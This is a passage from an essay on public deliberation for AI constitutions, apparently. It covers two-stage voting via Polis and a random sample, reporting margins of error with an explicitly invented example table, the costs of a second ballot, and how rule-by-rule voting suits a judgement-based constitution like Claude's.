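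The first stage needs more flexibility because nobody knows what participants will propose. Gelauff recommends deciding in advance how to admit new statements and documenting the policy. Once voting closes, organisers should clean the data and run their own analysis of all the votes, because the groups Polis reports depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. They could name one main analysis beforehand and publish the others as checks, to avoid trying several and choosing the most convenient.

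### Publishing the uncertainty

Each published rule should come with the exact wording people voted on, the statements it came from, and the votes in each group. The invented results below are for 260 people in one group and 140 in the other. The plan requires at least 75% support in both groups. The ranges are 95% margins of error.

| Rule | Larger group | Smaller group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
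| A | 95% (92–98%) | 92% (88–97%) | Adopt |
| B | 88% (84–92%) | 79% (73–86%) | Provisional |
| C | 93% (90–96%) | 64% (56–72%) | Leave out |

Rule B meets the standard, but its true support in the smaller group could be below 75%. Marking it as provisional shows readers and developers that the evidence is weaker. The organisers could collect more votes on it before training, or include it and review it before the next model. They could also use it less often in training. Huang and colleagues considered doing this by basing how often training used a statement on its score.

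Margins of error for individual rules understate the uncertainty in the whole list. With 95 rules and two groups, there are 190 estimates, and about nine or ten of the true values would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance. For each rule, organisers can also report the share of bootstrap draws in which it qualifies. They can add how much more likely supporters would have to be to respond than opponents for the rule to no longer qualify after correcting for that difference.

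### The case against a second stage

A second ballot of this size roughly doubles the number of votes to collect, and a random sample costs more to recruit than an opt-in panel. If borderline rules barely affect the trained model, the money might be better spent testing whether the model follows the rules everybody supports. Organisers could save some of the money by running a smaller first stage, since that stage is mainly for finding candidate rules.

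The vote itself need not cause a long delay. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's main survey collected 1,850 interviews, averaging 15 minutes each, in about a week. But they used quotas to sample from an existing online panel. Recruiting a new random sample and following up with people who don't respond would take longer. Preparing the ballot also takes time.

A second stage would also make participation less open. People in it couldn't add a missing rule, and those who proposed the original statements would see strangers make the final decision. A comment box could collect ideas for the next round, but they wouldn't be put to a vote in this one. These limits weaken the claim that every participant has an equal say, although the second group may represent the public better.

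Voting on separate rules also suits some constitutions better than others. Claude's current constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in a conversation published by Lawfare, is a 20,000-word document that relies more on practical judgement than on rigid rules. Voting on it sentence by sentence would make little sense. For a document like this, organisers could ask people to vote on the main commitments and judge how it applies to difficult cases, but the developer would still decide how to turn the results into text.
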